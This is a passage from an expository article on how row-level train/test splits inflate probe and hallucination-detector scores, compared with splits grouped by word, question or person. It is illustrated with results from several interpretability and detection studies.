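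To measure the effect, Levy and colleagues trained a classifier only on the identity of the second word, so it could only memorise. They then added the word vectors. In a second experiment, they randomly divided the vocabulary into training words and test words, and kept only pairs with both words in the same set. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

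| Dataset | Random split: second word's identity only | Random split: word vectors added | Disjoint words: best classifier | Disjoint words: second word's vector only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.408 | 0.375 |
| BLESS 2011 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.637 |
| Baroni 2012 | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.663 |
| Turney 2014 | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

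On BLESS, the word vectors did no better than pure memorisation, and the best score fell by almost 0.3 once the training and test sets shared no words. On the other four datasets it fell by 0.03 to 0.05. Part of each drop probably comes from having less training data, because about half of all pairs mixed a training word with a test word and had to be discarded.

That loss is hard to avoid when a row belongs to two groups. If half the words are for training, a quarter of randomly formed pairs have both words in the training set, a quarter have both in the test set, and half have one in each. Five-fold cross-validation over words holds out a fifth of the words in each round, which leaves 64% of pairs for training but only 4% for testing, so the five rounds together test only a fifth of the pairs.

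Even when the training and test sets shared no words, the classifiers had not learned the relation. Levy and colleagues recombined the words of true pairs into false ones such as (banana, animal). Across all datasets and settings, the classifiers accepted these false pairs at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted true pairs. They had learned which words make good categories, and this also applies to words not seen in training.

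The linear classifiers give this result because, on two vectors placed side by side, they add a score for the first word to a score for the second. The totals for (cat, animal) and (banana, fruit) therefore sum to the same number as the totals for (cat, fruit) and (banana, animal). If both true pairs score above zero, at least one of the false pairs must as well, regardless of how the data is split.

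Recent work on language models uses stricter versions of the disjoint split. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) splits by lemma (dictionary form) instead of by word, so that "leg" and "legs" stay together, and repeats the division for every fold. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes the vectors that a model stores for its vocabulary entries, where "dog" and "Dog" are separate rows. It acknowledges that its row-level split can separate them and repeats the probe with a split grouped by lemma. However, all the figures and tables in its probe appendix use the row-level split.

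### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the ordinary split and changed the labels. Their *control task* for part-of-speech tagging works as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Relabel every token, in training and test data alike, with the tag drawn for its type.
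4. Train a probe of the same design on the new labels and measure its test accuracy.

Suppose the control task randomly assigns "run" the preposition tag. "Run" is then labeled a preposition in both "they run" and "a long run", while "walk" may be labeled an adverb. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and recalling its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control task.

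In a control task, each word type must get one random label that all its occurrences share. If each row got its own random label, the task could not measure whether the probe memorizes word types. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task more loosely, as assigning random labels to inputs.

Control accuracy has a ceiling because a probe has to guess the tag of any word that was absent from training. If 96% of test tokens were words that appeared in training and guesses were right 10% of the time, the ceiling would be 96.4%.

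Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, using the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-tagged English sentences. They compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer of their own and can therefore draw curved boundaries. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
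| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the control task. Its lead on the real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowers its score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the control task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, helped much less reliably. It lowered the selectivity of a probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

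Control accuracy measures how well a probe can memorize words when it has no other way to predict the labels. On the real task, the probe may use other information, so the linear probe's control accuracy of 71.2% does not mean that 71.2 of its 97.2 points on the real task come from memory. Control accuracy can even exceed real-task accuracy. When Hewitt and Liang tested probes that predict which other word each word depends on, the probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7.

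Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second on the real tags, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4. The first layer may have been more accurate only because words are easier to identify there. The second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than an untrained network, which scored 96.3%, but its control accuracy was much lower, 65.2% to 75.7%. Probes on the second layer therefore did slightly better on real tags with less access to word identity, which is better evidence that training added grammatical information than the 0.3-point lead alone.

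These comparisons show that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe, which critics have used as an argument against the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe, which uses prompts in place of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are unlike language, because in a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best possible model just memorises the tags and guesses the most common one for unknown words. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how compactly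 the labels can be encoded using a probe, and report that this does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states. Between layers, it partly measures how well each layer preserves the word.

### Control tasks and grouped splits

Under a split grouped by word type, a probe tested on "run" has never trained on that word, so it has no tag to recall. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of times a character occurs in a word, argues that such a split makes control tasks unnecessary. This is right as far as recall is concerned, because a probe would score at chance on a control task with this split.

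But a grouped score does not show how a probe got its score under the ordinary split, which is the score reported in most published work on tagging. It also doesn't show, as the control task did for ELMo, that two probes with equal accuracy differ greatly in their capacity to memorise. The control task measures that capacity but cannot show whether the probe used it. A probe with a large capacity to memorise may still have learned a general rule that works equally well on new words, and the only way to establish this is to test it on held-out words.

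Both checks miss clues that different words share. If a probe has learned that words ending in "-ly" are adverbs, it will tag "slowly" correctly without having seen the word or using the rest of the sentence. Random tags don't depend on word endings, so control accuracy does not reveal this either. Hewitt and Liang found a probable case in their probes' errors. Their more flexible probe often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, apparently because of its final *s*, while the linear probe made this mistake much less often.

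Another control tests whether a probe detects a word's tag in a particular sentence or only the word's usual tag. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to positions in a model's written reasoning instead of words. The probes predict whether copying a hidden state from one position into another run of the model recovers the answer. Copying from early positions succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control for this gives each position a single random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among the hidden states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between a label and its individual hidden state. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, with an average lead in AUROC of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284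 on Llama 3.1 8B.

For tagging, the same control would shuffle the true tags of "run" among its tokens. The probe could still learn that "run" is usually a verb, but not in which sentences it is one. Any higher accuracy on the unshuffled tags would have to come from context, and only ambiguous words could contribute to it.

### Unseen words are mostly rare

In *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, Rosa and colleagues (2020) argue against scoring a probe only on the words in an ordinary test set that never occurred in training, because these words are not representative of the language. Frequent words almost always occur in the training sentences, so the unseen words are mostly rare. Comparing accuracy on seen and unseen words is unreliable for the same reason, since the seen words are also more frequent on average.

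Their alternative makes the two sets comparable:

1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves, and train the probe on the first half only.
2. Call a word *seen* if it occurs in the first half but not in the second, and *unseen* if it occurs in the second but not in the first.
3. Score the probe on the seen and unseen words of the test set separately, ignoring all other words.

A coin toss decided which half each sentence went to, so the two sets of words had the same expected mix of frequencies and tags. Any systematic difference in accuracy must come from having trained on the word. Rosa and colleagues applied this method to a Czech-to-English translation network, repeating each run ten times with new halves. They compared the network's word embeddings, which are the same for a word in every sentence, with its encoder's output states, which depend on the context.

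| Input and probe | 50 sentences: seen / unseen | Gap | 30,000 sentences: seen / unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, linear | 98.5 / 74.3 | 24.1 | 93.5 / 88.0 | 5.4 |
| Embeddings, hidden layer | 98.5 / 76.6 | 21.8 | 98.4 / 94.2 | 4.1 |
| Output states, linear | 90.5 / 87.3 | 3.3 | 95.8 / 95.9 | 0.0 |
| Output states, hidden layer | 97.7 / 93.3 | 4.4 | 97.7 / 96.1 | 1.6 |

With enough training data, memorisation disappeared for a linear probe on output states, which did no better on the words it had trained on than on comparable new ones. This is reassuring for the most common kind of probe. It also shows why control accuracy is a poor estimate of actual recall, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe could memorise random tags for most words. The comparison is loose because the networks and languages differ.

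The two methods seem to give conflicting results about training set size. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes were more selective when trained on fewer sentences, while the gap in the table is widest with the fewest sentences. A small training set contains fewer word types, which lowers the ceiling of the control task and raises selectivity even if the probe memorises every word it has seen. This ceiling does not affect the results of Rosa and colleagues, who compare only words that the training data could have included.

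Rosa and colleagues admit that their own sample also leans towards rare words. If a word occurs in *n* training sentences, the chance that all of them fall in the second half is about (1/2)ⁿ, or one in two for a word in a single sentence and about one in 1,000 for a word in ten. Words like "the" never enter the sample. The researchers accept this for very frequent words, which they expect a network to treat as special cases, but regard the shortage of medium-frequency words as a real weakness.

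The objection has less force against grouped *k*-fold cross-validation. If the groups are word types, every token gets an out-of-fold prediction, so frequent words count in full. However, holding out a frequent word also removes all its examples from the training set. When "the" is in the test fold, the probe must learn what a determiner is from "a", "this" and a few others, and may fail on "the" for lack of examples even though the layer encodes determiners well. Information can also leak across the split, because the hidden state of a training word may carry information about a held-out word next to it. Rosa and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier study that divided the vocabulary in this way.

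### Seen, novel and grouped accuracy

A study of purchase records shows most clearly how far a seen-minus-unseen gap can differ from the inflation of a score. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) trained classifiers to assign commodity codes to short descriptions of items bought by the state of California. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so under a row-level split about 60% of test rows have a description that also occurs in training. The grouped split keeps all rows with the same description together. One of the classifiers, DistilBERT, is a small language model. Gupta retrained its weights for the task, so it is not a probe, but the comparison of splits works the same way.

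| Classifier | Row-level split | Seen rows | Novel rows | Seen minus novel | Grouped split | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 43.8 | 54.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 40.4 | 3.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 45.9 | 56.0 | 31.9 | 24.1 | 40.8 | 5.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 43.0 | 53.0 | 29.2 | 23.8 | 34.5 | 8.6 |
| Nearest class centre | 23.3 | 28.7 | 15.7 | 13.0 | 21.9 | 1.3 |

The inflation is the row-level score minus the grouped score, calculated from unrounded figures. For DistilBERT it is 3.4 points, about a seventh of the 24.4-point gap between seen and novel rows. The size of the gap does not predict the inflation. The first three classifiers have nearly the same gap, but the inflation for nearest neighbour, which copies the code of the most similar training row, is two and a half times that for DistilBERT.

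The bias that Rosa and colleagues described is part of the explanation. Gupta trained on 200,000 of the 343,484 rows. If a test row's description occurs on four other rows, the chance that none of them is in training is about 3%. The novel rows are therefore mostly one-off purchases, which may be harder to classify whatever the split. The grouped test set also contains common items, because grouping holds out all copies of an item together. Gupta adds that grouping still leaves near-duplicates and shared brand names in both the training and test sets, and makes the training set more varied, which helps the classifier.

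A rough calculation separates the two parts of DistilBERT's gap. Novel rows made up 41.8% of the row-level test set. If rows of this kind have the same share of the grouped test set and are still 29.6% correct, the remaining rows must be 48.2% correct to bring the total to 40.4%, even though the classifier has never seen their descriptions. Having seen a description would then add 5.8 points (54.0 minus 48.2), and the other 18.6 points of the gap would reflect which items are common. This benefit would be somewhat larger if the more varied training set helps with one-off items.

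The novel score is still the relevant one for a classifier that only receives unfamiliar items. In a commercial product that Gupta founded, the software first looks up items that the customer has already coded and passes only the rest to a classifier. Reviewers accepted 351 of 1,084 suggestions for those remaining items, or 32.4%. This is close to the 31.9% that naive Bayes scored on novel rows and well below the 40.8% it scored on the grouped split. The match is suggestive at best, since the taxonomies differ and the three customers' acceptance rates spanned about nine percentage points.

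### Word identity across the layers of modern models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied Hewitt and Liang's control to 25 language models and six languages. At every layer, one probe predicts a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and another predicts its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. The control gives every word form a random class. The table shows the percentage accuracy of linear probes for English inflection, followed by their accuracy on the control.

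| Model | First layer | Middle | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 93.4 / 58.6 | 97.7 / 42.1 | 95.1 / 34.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 94.2 / 92.5 | 97.4 / 55.8 | 95.3 / 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.2 / 87.1 | 97.4 / 49.2 | 96.2 / 46.5 |

The probe's accuracy on real inflection labels hardly changes with depth, but its accuracy on random control labels falls steeply. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the probe learns random labels for word forms almost as well as real inflections, so its 94.2% accuracy on inflection could come entirely from recalling word forms. At the last layer, a probe can recall far fewer words but still predicts inflection about as well. This supports Li and Subramani's conclusion that inflection stays readable throughout the models while word identity fades.

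A probe can reach the control accuracy of 92.5% on random labels only if roughly nine in ten test tokens, or more, have a form that also occurred in training. Li and Subramani stratified their data but did not group it by word, so the inflection scores mostly measure performance on words the probe saw in training. How much the scores would fall on new words is unknown.

Linear probes predict English lexemes with an accuracy that starts between 83% and 98% and declines with depth, while selectivity stays below 0.19 everywhere. Li and Subramani think this suggests that the high early accuracy comes from surface correlations. They also caution that lexeme prediction has far more classes than inflection prediction and that rare words cause most of the errors.

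A simpler reason for the low selectivity is that the word form almost entirely determines the lexeme, so the real task is itself close to a control task. The main difference is that "walk" and "walked" share a label in the real task but usually don't in the control. Chinese words barely change form, so the two tasks should be nearly the same in that language. Linear selectivity for Chinese lexemes is indeed within 0.003 of zero in almost every model and layer reported, even where accuracy is 98%. Low selectivity is therefore not evidence against a layer encoding the lexeme.

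A grouped split could test lexemes more directly if it grouped examples by word form instead of by lexeme. Holding out whole lexemes would remove their classes from training, as holding out source tables did for Younes and colleagues. If "walk" and "walks" were in training and every "walked" was in the test fold, the probe could not succeed by relying on a memorized form. It would have to use what the hidden states of the three forms share.

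## Repeated answers to one question, repeated questions about one person

Language models sometimes give fluent answers that are wrong, which researchers call *hallucination*. Many hallucination detectors are probes that predict whether an answer is wrong from the hidden states the model computed while writing it. To get enough training data, researchers often let the model answer each question several times and label every answer, so each row is an answer and each group contains the answers to one question.

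Answers to one question are less uniform than the tags of one word, since ten attempts may be all wrong, all correct, or mixed. How much a probe gains from recognising the question depends on the proportion of correct attempts.

### Ten answers to one question

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured the effect of splitting the data without grouping answers by question. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B to generate ten short answers to every question in four datasets: TriviaQA (9,960 questions), NQ-Open (3,610), TruthfulQA (817) and TyDiQA-GP (440), which supplies a passage containing the answer. They counted an answer as correct if its wording or meaning was close enough to a reference answer, according to two automatic measures.

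A question is *known* to a model if at least one of the model's ten answers to it is correct. Only known questions may enter the training set. The question-level split assigns 75% of them to training, each with all its answers, and the rest to testing. The answer-level split pools the answers and assigns 75% of those to training, regardless of which question they answer. Both splits use the same answers, labels, features and training procedure.

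Under the answer-level split, each answer has a 0.75 chance of landing in training. A question avoids being on both sides only if all ten answers land in training, with probability 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056, or all ten land in the test set, with probability 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. So the chance that a question lands on both sides is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

In their TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP splits, Sharma and colleagues observed between 92.6% and 95.7%.

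This figure understates the problem, because nearly all the questions that stay on one side are entirely in training and don't count toward the test score. For a test answer to a known question, the chance that at least one of the other nine answers is in training is 1 − 0.25⁹, so only about four such test answers in a million have none there. A typical one has six or seven.

### Gains of up to 13 points

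Sharma and colleagues compared three detectors. Their own, LOTUS, takes nine middle layers, summarises how each entry of the hidden state varies over the tokens of the answer, compresses the result to 896 numbers and trains a random forest of 200 decision trees on them. ACT-ViT condenses the activations into a grid of layers and token positions and trains a small transformer on it. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which starts from the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a prediction of the next word. It keeps only the directions of the hidden state that barely affect this prediction, on the theory that they carry reasoning rather than wording. A small neural network then scores every token, and the answer receives the highest token score.

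The table gives each detector's AUROC in per cent, first under the question-level split and then under the answer-level split, with the gain in brackets. All figures are averages over five random splits.

| Model and dataset | HARP | LOTUS | ACT-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 67.73 → 81.03 (+13.30) | 79.29 → 91.14 (+11.85) | 79.11 → 82.92 (+3.81) |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 77.54 → 85.16 (+7.62) | 87.83 → 94.03 (+6.20) | 85.40 → 87.58 (+2.18) |
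| Qwen, TriviaQA | 88.75 → 92.50 (+3.75) | 91.69 → 94.05 (+2.36) | 92.77 → 93.59 (+0.82) |
| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | 79.90 → 91.75 (+11.85) | 87.86 → 94.72 (+6.86) | 82.82 → 86.81 (+3.99) |
| LLaMA, NQ-Open | 80.56 → 86.56 (+6.00) | 85.36 → 91.96 (+6.60) | 82.98 → 87.39 (+4.41) |
| LLaMA, TruthfulQA | 79.58 → 84.84 (+5.26) | 89.19 → 94.41 (+5.22) | 89.07 → 90.68 (+1.61) |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 82.54 → 88.08 (+5.54) | 84.69 → 89.48 (+4.79) | 87.80 → 89.66 (+1.86) |
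| LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP | 74.99 → 85.65 (+10.66) | 82.49 → 90.07 (+7.58) | 79.43 → 84.72 (+5.29) |

The answer-level split raises every score, by 8.0 points on average for HARP, 6.4 for LOTUS and 3.0 for ACT-ViT. Because the gains differ, the order of the three detectors changes in three of the eight settings. LOTUS overtakes ACT-ViT on TriviaQA with Qwen, and HARP overtakes ACT-ViT on TyDiQA-GP with both models. LOTUS stays ahead of HARP in all eight settings.

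Even when the ranking of methods stays the same, the margins can change greatly. On NQ-Open with Qwen, LOTUS leads ACT-ViT by 0.18 points under the question-level split and by 8.22 under the answer-level split. Sharma and colleagues based their main results on the question-level split, which is less favorable to their own method.

According to Sharma and colleagues, HARP's released code splits by answer, and ACT-ViT's does something similar. Splitting by answer and splitting by question produce training and test sets of almost the same size, so readers could not tell from the reported sizes which split a study had used. Hu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 92.8% for HARP on TriviaQA, 7.5 points above the best earlier method. Sharma and colleagues ran the released code on their own Qwen answers and got 92.50% with its original split, but 88.75% when they split by question. For LLaMA, their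 scores under the original split were 0.95 to 4.82 points below the published ones, for reasons they could not identify. This gap does not affect the comparison between splits, because both use the same answers.

An answer-level split also distorts comparisons with methods that need no labelled answers. Lexical Similarity, one such method, measures how much the ten answers agree with each other and scores 65.95% on NQ-Open with Qwen. HARP beats it by 1.8 points under the question-level split. With HARP's answer-level score, the lead would appear to be about 15 points, because the answer-level split raises HARP's score but doesn't affect a method that isn't trained.

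### What a detector could remember

Suppose a detector has learned only how the training answers to each question were labelled. If nine of a question's ten answers are wrong, it will predict that the test answers are wrong and usually be right. If five are wrong and five correct, its predictions will usually be wrong. For example, if four wrong and three correct answers are in training, one wrong and two correct answers remain for testing, so predicting "wrong" for all three gets only one right. Lopsided questions therefore resemble the wet streets in the first example, where a photograph's label was constant, and evenly divided questions resemble the pairs of true and false captions. The gains in the table suggest that the lopsided questions outweigh the evenly divided ones.

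Merely recognising questions from training may also help a detector. Both models answered some questions wrong every time, and Sharma and colleagues put all the answers to these questions into the question-level test set. The answer-level test set presumably contains them too, since it is about as large. None of these questions appears in training, so a detector that assigns lower hallucination scores to familiar questions would give many correct answers lower scores than these wrong ones, without assessing any answer.

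A third possibility is that the detector memorizes the answer itself. A model asked the same question several times may repeat its answer, and the copies will have the same label. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), which generated three answers per question, gives an example in which the model LLaDA incorrectly answered a question about Dickens with "Bleak House" all three times. Under a row-level split, a detector could train on two of these answers and classify the third correctly because it had memorized them. The study avoided this by never scoring a prompt with a detector that had trained on it.

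In the sum-of-rows model, relatives matter less as the training set grows. Averaged over both models and all three detectors, the gain is indeed smallest on TriviaQA, the largest dataset (3.2 points, against 7.7 on TyDiQA-GP, the smallest dataset). NQ-Open fits less well, since its average gain is also 7.7 points even though it has over 3,600 questions. This may be partly because Qwen could correctly answer notably few of them, which left less training data.

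The size of a detector's input does not predict how much it gains from shared questions. HARP gained the most, and its input is 256 numbers per token, far fewer than ACT-ViT uses. The random forest in LOTUS may be prone to memorising for the same reason as the decision trees in Wesley's newspaper study, but Sharma and colleagues did not compare classifiers under both splits.

The answer-level score would suit a help desk that receives the same few hundred questions every day and has already checked earlier answers to them. Most other uses call for the question-level score, which requires each question to have a single identifier. A question with two identifiers could end up in both the training and test data. Sharma and colleagues merged duplicate TriviaQA questions for this or a similar reason.

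### Hard questions and wrong answers

Grouping by question prevents a detector from relying on memorised questions, but not from learning which kinds of question are hard. For example, questions about obscure people may produce distinctive hidden states and also get more wrong answers. A detector could learn this pattern from the training questions and apply it to new ones without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

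Consider three test questions with ten answers each, and a detector that gives every answer to a question the same hallucination score:

| Question | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Unknown | 0 | 10 | 0.9 |

The usual AUROC pools all answers and compares each wrong one with each correct one, which here gives 20 × 10 = 200 pairs. In 181 of them, the wrong answer has the higher score. In another 18, both answers are to the easy question or both are to the hard one, and their scores tie, so each pair counts as half. In the last pair, the wrong answer to the easy question scores below the correct answer to the hard one. The pooled AUROC is (181 + 9) / 200 = 95%.

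*Within-question AUROC* uses only pairs from the same question. That leaves the 18 ties, each counted as half, so the score is 9 / 18 = 50%, the same as guessing. The unknown question drops out because it has no correct answer. Questions also count unequally, since a question with five correct and five wrong answers supplies 25 pairs, while one with a single correct answer and nine wrong ones supplies nine.

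Sharma and colleagues calculated both measures under the question-level split for two of their datasets. Each cell gives the pooled AUROC, then the within-question AUROC, in per cent.

| Detector | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | LLaMA, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 77.5 / 67.8 | 79.9 / 82.7 | 79.6 / 67.8 | 75.0 / 75.9 |
| ACT-ViT | 85.4 / 78.5 | 82.8 / 81.9 | 89.1 / 83.5 | 79.4 / 80.5 |
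| LOTUS | 87.8 / 82.1 | 87.9 / 88.1 | 89.2 / 82.7 | 82.5 / 81.3 |

All three detectors score well above 50% within questions, so none of them works only by spotting hard questions. On TruthfulQA, the within-question scores are 5.6 to 11.8 points lower than the pooled scores. HARP's score drops the most, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that more of its pooled score comes from differences between questions. On TyDiQA-GP, the two measures differ by less than three points, perhaps because the model can look up each answer in the supplied passages, which makes the questions more equal in difficulty.

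The within-question scores rest on few questions. With Qwen on TyDiQA-GP, each test set has about 940 to 1,040 usable pairs. Each question contributes at most 25 pairs, so these come from at least 38 questions, and a quarter of the dataset is only 110 questions. In this setting, LOTUS's score had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across five random splits. ACT-ViT's lead of 0.8 points over LOTUS on TruthfulQA with LLaMA is well within variation of that size. Confidence intervals for these scores should be computed by resampling questions rather than answers.

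Which measure to use depends on the purpose. The pooled score is fair for flagging doubtful answers to questions from many different users, because recognising hard questions helps with that task. Picking the best of ten answers to one question requires the within-question score. So does testing the claim that hidden states encode whether an answer is true, because a question's difficulty exists before the model starts to answer.

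Probes can show some pooled skill before the network has done much processing. Sharma and colleagues trained logistic regressions on single layers of Qwen, using five-fold cross-validation grouped by question. On TruthfulQA, the probe on the embedding layer, which represents each token of the answer without its context, scored 82.3%, compared with 87.9% at the best layer. A classifier can evidently do well on this dataset using only the words in the answer.

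Within-question AUROC does not remove every such cue either. Two answers to one question can differ in length, and long answers tend to overlap less with a short reference, so the automatic labels probably depend partly on length. LOTUS scores could also depend on length, because the largest activation over an answer's tokens tends to rise with the number of tokens. Comparing detectors with a baseline that uses only surface features such as length would show how much the detectors add.

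### Four attempts at one maths problem

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) included such a baseline and found much less inflation than Sharma and colleagues did. They gave 35,854 hard maths problems to the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model Qwen3. Each model wrote out its reasoning, called a *trace*, four times per problem (eight times for 146 problems), which gave 144,000 traces per model. A probe read the hidden states at successive steps of a trace and predicted whether the final answer was correct. The probe was a transformer with over 15 million parameters, so it had ample capacity to memorise.

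The main results use a split by problem. For comparison, Subhnil and colleagues also assigned individual traces to training or validation in a ratio of 70 to 30. Under this trace split, 97.6% of validation traces shared a problem with at least one training trace. The expected share is about 97.3%, because the other three traces from the same problem are all in validation with probability 0.3³ = 0.027.

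This 97.6% is a share of rows and the 94.4% for questions is a share of groups, so comparing them doesn't show that the overlap is worse here. Counted by problem, the chance of landing on both sides is only 1 − 0.7⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 75%. Counted by row, the overlap in Sharma's answer-level split is almost exactly 100% among known questions.

In the table, the probe *misses* a wrong trace if it gives the answer at least a 50% chance of being correct. Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong traces by letting the model continue from intermediate points. In some traces, the model could not solve the problem even from the start. In others, it could no longer recover after some point partway through, and in others it could still have reached the right answer at the end.

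| Measure | 4B, by trace | 4B, by problem | 8B, by trace | 8B, by problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for wrong answers | 0.8165 | 0.8136 | 0.8165 | 0.8088 |
| Missed: out of reach from the start | 71.7% | 71.7% | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| Missed: unrecoverable partway | 74.2% | 71.4% | 82.3% | 81.5% |
| Missed: recoverable to the end | 46.9% | 49.0% | 52.2% | 46.6% |

The trace split raises the AUROC by 0.003 for the smaller model and 0.008 for the larger one. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation over five training runs under the problem split (0.005 and 0.008), though the second is only slightly smaller. They are also small compared with the probe's lead of about 0.035 over the baseline, a classifier that uses eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model checks its work.

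Several differences between the studies could explain why sharing problems between training and validation had so little effect. Each validation trace has on average two traces of the same problem in the training set, rather than six or seven. Those two have little influence among about 100,000 training traces. Two long attempts at a maths problem also probably have less in common than two short answers to a trivia question. No experiment has tested these explanations separately, and a near-zero effect in this dataset does not justify splitting by row in another.

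The choice of split changed a comparison between kinds of failure more than it changed the AUROC. Subhnil and colleagues estimated how much more often the probe misses traces that became unrecoverable partway than traces that stayed recoverable, after adjusting for length, difficulty and two other variables. They had decided in advance to count only differences above 0.08 as an effect. For the smaller model, the difference exceeded this threshold under the trace split (0.085, 95% interval 0.061 to 0.110) but not under the problem split (0.037, 95% interval 0.012 to 0.064). For the larger model, it exceeded the threshold under both splits (0.119 and 0.125).

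That shift may not be caused by the probe remembering problems. When a trace stays recoverable, other attempts at the same problem often succeed, so a probe that remembers the labels of those attempts should be too optimistic and miss more of these traces under the trace split. The probe does miss more of them for the larger model, but it misses slightly fewer for the smaller model, where the estimate moved. The smaller model has only about 1,200 such traces, so this result could be due to chance.

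### Several questions about one scientist

Grouping by question is not enough if several questions concern the same person. In the ScientistQA dataset, a model must choose which of two scientists fits a description. One part of the dataset for Llama-3.1-8B has 1,077 questions, divided by person into 335 groups of about three. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested two hallucination detectors on these questions, once with all of each person's questions in a single fold and once with questions assigned to folds at random.

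The simpler detector is a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), that reads a hidden state from a middle layer of the model. The other is their own *perturbation detector*, which works by interfering with the question:

1. Neutralise each two-word span of the question in turn, and measure how much the model's preference for its chosen answer over the alternative changes.
2. Delete the span with the largest effect, and repeat the measurements on what remains.
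3. Combine these changes with compressed hidden states into 127 numbers, and train a logistic regression on them.

The idea is that a wrong answer often depends on one misleading keyword. Removing that keyword tends to lead the model to the right answer, whereas removing the key evidence for a right answer only leaves the model uncertain.

The table gives the AUROC of both detectors for three models. A question is "known" if a separate test showed that the model has the relevant facts.

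| Model and questions | MLP, by person | MLP, random | Perturbation, by person | Perturbation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Llama, all | 0.626 | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Mistral, known | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Mistral, all | 0.585 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.789 |
| Qwen, known | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |
| Qwen, all | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.720 | 0.768 |

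With random assignment, the two detectors are never more than 0.024 apart, and the MLP is ahead in two of the six rows. When the split keeps people separate, the perturbation detector leads by 0.14 to 0.17 in every row. With that split, the MLP scores between 0.565 and 0.626 on the full set of questions, not far above chance, so most of its apparent skill depended on having trained on questions about the same people.

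Some of the figures conflict with the paper's text, which gives the MLP's score by person on known questions as 0.730 for Llama, not 0.765. That would make the gain from random assignment 17.4 points instead of 13.9. According to the text, the comparison was also not completed for Mistral and Qwen, although the table includes both. The Llama rows are therefore the safest to rely on, and the conclusion is the same with either Llama score.

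Tong and colleagues also caution that the evaluation procedure changed along with the split. The scores by person come from five-fold cross-validation, while the random ones come from single held-out test sets. This difference probably accounts for little of the MLP's gain. The MLP trained on 70% of the questions in the random condition and about 80% in the grouped one, which should have favoured the grouped score. The perturbation detector's procedure changed in a similar way, and it gained only 0.009 on the known Llama questions. Cross-validation could still have hurt the MLP more if its scores from different folds were on different scales and were pooled. Running both splits with the same five-fold procedure would show how much of the gain comes from the split.

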